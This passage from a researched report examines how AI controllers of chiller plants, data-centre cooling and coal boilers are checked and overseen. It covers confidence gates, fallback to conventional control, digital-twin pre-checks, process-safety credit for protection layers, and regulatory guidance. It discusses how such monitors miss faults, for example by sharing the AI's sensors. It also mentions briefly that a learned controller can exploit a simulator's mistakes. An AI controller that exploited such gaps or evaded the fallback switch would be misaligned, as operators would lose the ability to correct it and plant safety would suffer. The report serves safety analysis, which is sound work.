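The early models that ignored the proposed action would have made the filter useless. If a model predicts from the plant's state alone, all 100,000 candidate actions get the same predicted temperature and standard deviation, so the filter passes all of them or none. Their energy scores are also identical, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

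Luo and colleagues responded with tests of cause and effect. They used engineers' knowledge and past data to collect a few dozen relationships that a sound model should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of heat), but less at 800 tons. To test this, the team took a recorded state, changed only the number of chillers, and compared the predicted change in power with the known one. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average result on these tests, and sometimes accepted a larger ordinary prediction error if the model responded correctly to the settings.

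These tests check the model's response to an action, which both the confidence gate and the check on predicted measurements assume is correct. However, the tests only cover relationships people already know. If nobody has tried a combination of settings, there is no known answer to compare with the model's.

The team also found problems in the sensor data, including missing and impossible values, sudden jumps and readings that never changed. Some sensors used different units from the constraint definitions. This mismatch can make a correct limit miss a violation. For example, if a maximum of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, water at 50°F gives a reading of 10 and passes.

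Automatic checks caught many of these faults during the trials and filled short gaps with earlier readings. People found other faults only by watching the system closely or after the AI had lost control of the plant. Several times during the experiment, engineers also changed the program that turns the AI's settings into equipment commands. After a change, the same setting may have a slightly different effect, which the model can learn only from new data.

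### Taking the AI out of control

The conventional controller ran each plant by default. The AI could send recommendations, but the plant ignored them until an operator turned on a switch for AI control. After that, control could return to the conventional controller for several reasons:

- the AI had broken a constraint by more than a tolerated amount
- it had produced no action, because of a software fault or conflicting constraints
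- DeepMind and Google's team or Trane's was uncomfortable with its recommendations

After someone manually removed the AI from control, Trane had to turn the switch back on before the AI could resume. This fallback was simple, the building's staff already understood it, and it did not depend on the AI's software working. The rule about broken constraints, however, acts only after the measurement has crossed its limit. That is acceptable in an office building, where slightly warm water does little harm in five minutes, but less so in a plant where crossing the limit is itself the accident.

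The paper doesn't report how many times the AI was removed from control or how the energy comparison treated those periods. If the AI lost control mainly in difficult hours, and the analysis left those hours out or credited them to the conventional controller, the AI's average savings would look better than what an owner would see over a year. Settling this would require the share of the AI's assigned days on which it lost control, and the savings across all its assigned days, including the fallback hours.

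### Why the gate's own contribution is unknown

In the trials, nobody ran the AI without the pessimistic margin, with a different α, or without the building system's checks, so the results don't show how much each part contributed. Luo and colleagues explain that weather, equipment and sensors kept changing, and that a fair test of any one component would have required running two versions of the AI side by side for longer than the trials allowed.

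Suppose a serious violation occurs on 2 percent of days with the gate and 4 percent of days without it. By a rough calculation, engineers would need about 1,140 days with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If they alternated versions daily, the trial would take more than six years, and building owners would probably not agree to the days without the gate.

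Recording the gate's decisions is an easier way to measure its effect. At each step, the software can store both the action it chose and the one it would have chosen with no margin. If the two are the same 99 percent of the time, the gate adds little to energy use, and engineers can concentrate on the remaining 1 percent. The record can't establish what the rejected actions would have done, but it would show how often the gate changed the action. Neither Google nor Luo and colleagues have published that count.

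### How a strict gate limits its own training data

The conventional controller had produced roughly ten times as much data as the AI, but the data varied little. Even after the team corrected the models' inputs, the models could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected total power, although these pumps use a lot of it. In response, the team trained the models only on data from periods when the AI was in control. The team suspects that the conventional controller's fixed rules had tied the pumps so closely to other conditions that a model could not separate their effects.

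Useful data therefore came in slowly. A day of AI control gives 288 examples, about 14 of them exploratory. The AI was in control on alternate days, so three months gave roughly 650 exploratory actions, spread over 12 settings and all kinds of weather. But the facility managers expected the AI to match the conventional controller within a few weeks.

A confidence gate slows this down further. An untried action has a large standard deviation, so the gate rejects it, and the standard deviation stays large because the action remains untried. The exploration bonus can't break this loop because it applies only to actions that have already passed the temperature filter.

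The plant can get around the problem for continuous settings by changing them in small steps. Suppose the water temperature follows the setpoint exactly, the limit is 45°F, and the plant has never gone above 43°F. Beyond the highest setpoint tried so far, the standard deviation grows by 0.4°F per degree. With α = 1, the filter first allows setpoints up to about 44.4°F, and once the plant has tried that, up to 44.8°F. With the stricter α = 3, it first allows only 43.9°F and takes four rounds instead of two to reach 44.8°F.

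A pump can't be switched on in small steps. If the third pump never ran under the old rules and the models give different predictions of its effect, the filter may keep rejecting the action of running it for as long as the AI is in use. Someone then has to arrange a trial, for instance by running the third pump for an hour on a mild day with engineers watching. The gate could then use data from that hour to assess the action. The trial is best done when the load is low, because the plant then has spare capacity to recover.

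Training only on the AI's own data may also have a side effect that Luo and colleagues don't discuss. If the AI rarely chose settings that the old controller used safely for years, the new models' predictions for those settings can become less certain. The gate could then reject a return to ordinary operation as too uncertain, despite its safety record.

### Two thousand hours in a commercial data centre

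*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) handled unfamiliar actions differently. Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller entirely on past records, without experimenting on the plant. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, and ran for more than 2,000 hours between January and December 2024.

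The historical data was as narrow as in the chiller plants, because PID controllers had kept some fan speeds almost constant for long periods. Training therefore penalises actions that depart from the recorded ones. A second penalty is based on physics. One network predicts how the room will change over the next step, and another predicts the same change with time running backwards. The two predictions should cancel out. Where they don't, the model has probably not captured the physics, and training steers the controller away from actions that lead there.

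Both penalties act during training. The description of the deployed system includes no threshold that each new command must pass and no rule for returning control to the PID controllers. Its main safeguards are these:

- Before a controller ran the cooling units, the team evaluated it on recorded data and inspected its outputs without carrying them out.
- The data centre's operator at first allowed it to control only 4 of the 10 or 11 units in a room, then 6, and finally all of them.
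- The software discarded faulty sensor readings.
- Each command was the average of the controller's latest output and the four before it.

Averaging limits the damage from a single bad output but also delays a good response. If a fan runs at 50 percent and the controller calls for 100, the command rises to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and reaches 100 only 20 minutes after the first change. Starting with only four units was probably the stronger protection, because PID controllers ran the rest of the room and could make up for some of the AI's mistakes. That protection ended when the AI took over every unit.

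Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 percent, and that the aisles from which the servers draw cool air stayed within the 25°C limit. The savings are in the air-cooling units' energy per unit of server energy, and exclude the chillers that supply the cold water. The 21 percent figure comes from 24 hours in November with all the units in one room under AI control, compared with parts of two days in May. In a longer test, the AI ran four units for two weeks in June, then the PID controllers ran them for two weeks in July. The AI used less energy at every level of server load. This is useful evidence, but alternating the controllers daily would have controlled better for seasonal changes.

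Zero violations in 2,000 hours is compatible with up to about 13 a year, at 95 percent confidence, if we treat each hour as an independent trial. With all units under AI control, the two rooms save about 13 kW, worth some $11,000 a year at an assumed price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, put the loss above $1 million for nearly 20 percent of high-impact data-centre incidents. One additional outage of that size every 90 years would cancel the savings. A warm aisle usually falls well short of an outage, but 83 days of operation is too short a period to measure that margin.

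The team also built a small test room with 22 servers to try methods that were too risky for the data centre. In six-hour runs there, some other learning methods exceeded the temperature limit, but theirs did not. Making their controller more cautious, by increasing the penalty for high temperatures five- or tenfold, made little difference to its energy use in those conditions. Removing the physics penalty made the controller less efficient. However, these tests concerned training and did not include a filter on individual commands.

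There is some reason to add a layer that corrects a controller's actions before execution. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes work that did this after first training the controller to imitate existing control. This led to far fewer temperature violations than relying on penalties in the reward. The savings figures from China also come from the system's developers, and Global Data Solutions, which employs four of the paper's authors, provided some of the funding, so an independent trial would be valuable.

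### Filters on training data in coal plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that four large coal-fired power plants in China have deployed its system for controlling combustion, and that the system improved efficiency in real-world experiments. The project has the same lead researcher as the data-centre work. A generating unit has 70 to 100 major continuous controls, such as valves and air dampers. The paper estimates that a 0.5 percent improvement in a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

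DeepThermal has an explicit confidence gate, but it applies to simulated experience. The team trained a neural network on plant records to simulate combustion. They then trained the controller on a mixture of real records and simulated steps, using two filters to determine how far to trust each simulated step.

The first filter adds small random changes to the inputs and measures how much the simulator's prediction varies. For example, if the simulator predicts an efficiency of 92.0 percent, the filter keeps the step in the training data when slightly altered inputs give between 91.9 and 92.1, and discards it when they give between 90 and 94. The cut-off is based on how much the simulator's predictions vary on real records.

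A stable prediction can still be wrong, so the second filter estimates how common similar states and actions are in the plant's records. If they are rare, it keeps the step but lowers the reward. The controller can still learn from an unusual action, which a hard gate would have excluded, if the simulator's prediction is stable and the predicted benefit outweighs the penalty. This is a reasonable compromise in a simulator, where a bad action does no damage, but it would be much riskier on a live boiler.

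These filters make the controller less likely to learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, but they don't screen each command before it reaches the boiler. If a sensor fails or a new type of coal arrives, the trained controller still produces an action, so a separate check is needed to test whether that action is acceptable.

DeepThermal's training treats violations of safety limits on load, pressure and temperature as costs. It adds them up, with weights chosen by experts, and tries to keep the expected total below a threshold. Because only the total is limited, a permitted average cost of 1 per step lets nine steps without a violation make up for one step with a cost of 10. DeepThermal trains with Lagrangian relaxation, which raises the penalty whenever the cost is too high. Su and colleagues list this among the methods that encourage a controller to respect its constraints but cannot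 guarantee it. They also note that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant. A low average cost in training is therefore a poor substitute for a verification layer in the plant.

### A pre-check in a digital twin

DCVerse, a platform from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, is designed to check each action before it reaches the plant. Its core is a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to a particular site with fresh measurements. Several learned controllers propose actions, and the twin simulates each one. The software replaces any action that would break a limit with the nearest safe one, then selects the best candidate. An engineer can review the result and approve it, change it or switch to a more conservative strategy.

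Zhang and colleagues offer this partly as a response to falling trust. They cite a survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. An engineer who can see a simulated outcome has more information for judging a recommendation than one who sees only a setpoint.

The platform reportedly cut energy use by up to 4.09 percent while keeping temperature and humidity within their limits throughout. This saving was measured in a digital twin of a real cooling system, so it is not directly comparable with the 9 and 13 percent savings in the trials of Luo and colleagues.

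The twin's accuracy is good, but not good enough to settle small differences between controllers. Its predictions of total cooling power were off by 1.86 percent on average. A controller that set both the chilled-water temperature and the air-cooling units saved 4.09 percent, and one that set only the air-cooling units saved 3.08 percent, a gap smaller than the twin's average error. Part of that error may affect both controllers equally and cancel out, but only measurements at the real site could confirm it.

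As in the power-network simulations, a single digital twin trained the controllers, screened their actions and scored the result. If the twin overestimates how well a cooling tower works on humid days, the score will include savings that don't exist. A live trial could expose the error on the first humid day, provided the site's own controller still checks the measured temperature and can take over.

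## What regulators and safety standards ask for

Safety standards, laws and official guidance set out what operators must or should do, and why. They influence which filters a plant installs and who is responsible for them, but they don't report tests, so they are not evidence that a filter works.

### How the process industries count protection

Chemical plants and refineries have a method for deciding how much protection is enough, which long predates proposals to control them with AI. The method follows two international standards. IEC 61508 covers safety systems built from electronics and software in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries.

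Engineers start with an accident and something that could cause it. A protection layer is anything that can stop the cause from leading to the accident, such as an automatic shutdown, a relief valve, or an alarm that an operator answers. A layer counts only if it is independent, meaning that it still works when the original fault has occurred and the other layers have failed. It must also be able to prevent the accident by itself, and engineers must have a defensible figure for how often it fails.

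For an automatic shutdown, that figure determines its safety integrity level (SIL). These are the levels for shutdowns that rarely have to act:

| Level | Permitted failures when the shutdown has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The shutdown system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, a protection layer inside a control system that doesn't meet the standard counts for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Engineers also can't assume that such a control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

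### A calculation for the tank

Suppose the tank with the AI-controlled inlet valve holds petrol instead of water, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. About once in 10 years, a control fault or a bad command from the AI leaves the inlet open. A separate float switch then sounds an alarm, and the operator fails to stop the flow in time in 1 case out of 10. With only these protections, the tank would overflow once in 100 years. The company therefore needs a shutdown that fails at most once in 200 demands, which is SIL 2:

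0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 per year

Engineers can justify the 0.005 from how often the shutdown's parts fail and how often they are tested. For example, its sensor, logic and valve might together develop a hidden fault once in 100 years. If technicians test them every year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the shutdown is out of action 0.5 percent of the time. Testing every two years would double this to 1 percent, which is too high.

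Suppose the AI has a confidence gate that blocked 99 percent of harmful commands in tests. If the company counted the gate as a hundredfold reduction, the shutdown would have to work only half the time, and the company could buy a much cheaper one. But if half of the control faults start with a level sensor that reads low, and the gate uses the same sensor, the gate will miss all of those faults. It then fails to block 50.5 percent of harmful commands, and with the cheaper shutdown the tank overflows about once in 400 years, 50 times as often as the company will tolerate.

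### Why a confidence score seldom earns credit

The gate in this example fails the independence test because it uses the AI's own model and measurements, so an error in either can make both the AI and the gate wrong. The gate also does not protect against a valve that sticks open.

Even a gate with its own sensor would lack a defensible failure probability. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), from the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, states that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. The calculation for the shutdown assumes that parts break at a known rate and that technicians can repair them. A learned model doesn't wear out this way. It makes the same mistake whenever the same input occurs, and an annual test will miss the mistake unless it happens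 to include that input.

In a direct test, the gate would have to block 299 harmful commands in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it misses at most 1 in 100. If one such command occurs every 10 years, collecting 299 would take about 3,000 years of operation, so the commands would have to come from a simulator, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

Tests of a model may not show that it is still safe after retraining, because they covered the old version. Luo and colleagues, for example, retrained their chiller models every day. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the safety consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, considers systems that keep learning during operation. Their owners would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases.

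Ordinary software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 regulates how engineers develop it. They specify what the program should do and check the code against that specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, point out that a learned program takes its rules from training data, so its specification would also have to cover the data and the learning process. They found no standard released by then specifically for certifying machine learning. ISO/IEC 5469, on functional safety and AI, followed in 2024, but it is a technical report, which informs engineers without setting requirements.

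A gate can still reduce the number of bad commands that reach the plant, but the company can't use it to justify a weaker shutdown system. The company also can't claim that the gate has reduced control faults from one in 10 years to one in 1,000 years, because IEC 61511 sets a floor on the fault rate it can claim.

The on-site check is more likely to receive credit. If it has its own level switch and a few lines of fixed logic, engineers can build it as a safety function with a SIL. If it runs in the ordinary local controller, it can be credited with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, and only for faults that start outside that controller. The cloud check is unlikely to receive any credit if it runs on the AI's servers and uses the AI's measurements.

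### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance that advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They cite delays and the risk that problems escalate before anyone notices them. The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

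The agencies also advise owners to set thresholds for returning to conventional control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety, but they give no number. Because such a threshold can use measured results, it can catch errors that a confidence gate misses. For example, a cooling plant could return to its old rules if the water has been more than 1°C warmer than predicted in 5 percent of the day's cycles. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually. A plant that falls back on manual control therefore has to keep its operators in practice.

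Another recommendation is to compare the false alarm rate with how often real problems occur. Suppose 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of the harmful ones but rejects 5 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it rejects 99 harmful and 4,995 sound ones, so only about 2 percent of its rejections are justified. If each rejection sounds an alarm, operators will soon learn to ignore the alarms. CISA and its partners list such alarm overload among the risks of AI.

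For checking the AI's outputs, they suggest that operators learn to use other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

The agencies favour network designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI persistent access back in. That works for an AI that advises an operator, but it fits poorly with control from the cloud. A system like Google's has to send the plant a command every five minutes, and an intruder who took over the cloud service could use the same route. The on-site check then also serves as a security barrier, so nobody should be able to change its limits from the cloud.

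### Nuclear regulators: put the trust in the systems around the AI

The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sets no requirements and gives no regulatory guidance, according to its disclaimer. It sorts uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be. When AI helps to design a safety system, a failure could be serious, but people have time to check its work. When AI optimises a control system, they may not have time, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to cope when it fails.

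The regulators know of no way to calculate how often the AI fails, so they suggest relying on the wider design. Conventional systems can limit what the AI may send to the equipment. If every output within the limits is safe, an unexpected one is less likely to do harm. This is the same idea as a verification layer, and it works well when the safe range is fixed. In the tank, the safe range changes with the level, so the limiting system also needs a trustworthy level reading.

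The regulators also describe how an AI with no direct control can add risk. For example, it might study maintenance records at a nuclear plant and recommend less work on the turbine. The turbine may then trip more often and cause more reactor shutdowns, each of which places a demand on the protection systems. Similarly, in the tank calculation, if control faults happened twice as often, overflows would too, even though the alarm and the shutdown still passed all their tests.

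The UK regulator has since tried out these ideas with industry. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies drafted mock safety arguments for AI that reads X-ray images of welds and AI that helps characterise and sort radioactive waste. They found no fundamental reason why such systems couldn't fit the existing rules, but this finding is not a formal regulatory position. Neither system chooses settings for a running plant. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project that looked at real-time monitoring.

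The weld project's target is for the AI to have a 90 percent probability of detecting a serious defect, at 95 percent confidence, which is the current industry standard. A test on 29 defects with no misses would be enough to show this. The target applies to the AI's average performance, so it differs from a confidence threshold for each image.

In this project a radiographer would review every image in which the AI reports a serious defect, but only periodically check images the AI clears. The second check therefore protects better against false alarms than against missed defects, which are the dangerous error. If the AI missed 10 percent of serious defects and the radiographer looked at 5 percent of the cleared images, at least 9.5 percent of serious defects would get past both.

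One of the waste projects pairs an AI camera system with a gamma detector that uses no AI. The camera system finds items to remove, currently with about 80 percent detection performance, and the detector checks their radioactivity. Because the two measure different things, they should share few errors. As described, though, the detector checks items the AI has identified, so it may not help with items the AI misses.

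ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them if experience shows they are more burdensome than necessary. That is sensible if the early period includes enough difficult cases, which CrowdStrike's early releases did not. ONR adds that the licensed company stays legally accountable even when a supplier provides the AI. ONR (2026) plans to review the project after a year.

### Power-grid rules

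The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its operating standards apply whatever software a control room uses. Certified operators must staff control rooms, and they remain responsible for the grid when software advises them. Each transmission operator sets operating limits for its own part of the grid, using a method defined by a reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees a wider region. Someone must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if a line or generator failed.

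An assessment of the whole region could find the overload that occurs when two companies' AI systems each add 15 MW to the same line. However, an AI that acts every five minutes can make six decisions between assessments run at the minimum rate. Automating decisions at this pace would require more frequent assessments, or limits with enough margin for several actions in a row.

### The EU AI Act

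The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, lists high-risk AI systems in Annex III. They include systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

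Whether the Act covers an AI that saves energy in a cooling plant depends on the meaning of "safety component". The definition adopted in 2024 includes components that perform a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory text describes a narrower group of systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

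An energy optimiser has no protective function, so its supplier could argue that it falls outside the high-risk group. A learned model sold as a safety check on the optimiser's commands would more clearly belong in it. A check made of a few fixed rules written by engineers would probably not count as AI. The law could therefore place heavier duties on a learned check than on the AI it screens. This gives suppliers a reason to use fixed rules for the check, which is also good engineering in this case.

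Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. For some biometric identification systems, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for infrastructure.

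Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, which would include a fallback controller. Systems that keep learning must be designed to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Article 9 comes closest to setting a threshold. It requires suppliers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, but suppliers choose the values. Because these thresholds apply to testing, a supplier could meet them without any gate on individual actions.

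The Act leaves the details to European technical standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a supplier that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The work is well behind schedule, which was a main reason for postponing the duties. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. According to CISA and its partners, current international AI standards broadly suit office and business computing, not the operational technology used in industrial control.

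### Approval, limits and numbers

| Source | May the AI act without approval? | Who sets the limits? | Is there a numerical confidence threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | no specific rule for ordinary control | plant owner, after studying the hazards | no, but safety functions have failure targets |
| CISA and partners | yes, though they advise limiting it | owner or operator | no, owners choose when to revert |
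| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | possibly, if other systems can contain a failure | licensed company | no |
| NERC standards | no AI-specific rule, operators stay responsible | transmission operators and reliability coordinators | no |
| EU AI Act | yes, if people can oversee and stop it | supplier and operator share the duties | no, suppliers choose thresholds for testing |

Regulators have good reasons not to prescribe a single confidence threshold. The simulated truck and car needed thresholds that differed by a factor of ten, and the right level depends on how serious a mistake would be. A "95 percent confidence" requirement would also let through errors from the language models that state near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

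But an owner who sets the threshold keeps the savings from a loose one, while the neighbours may bear part of the loss from an accident. IEC 61511 offers a way to handle this. The company chooses how many overflows to tolerate, but it has to write down that target, the credit it claims for each layer and the evidence for that credit, so an inspector can challenge each figure. A regulator could ask for the same kind of record for a confidence gate, including the threshold, the reason for it, and how many actions the gate has rejected.

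When several companies share responsibility for limits, some limits can be missed. The AI's supplier knows what the model can predict, the operator knows the plant, and the pump's manufacturer knows how many starts a day the motor can stand. If the contract doesn't name one person to collect all these limits and approve changes to them, each company may assume another has done it.
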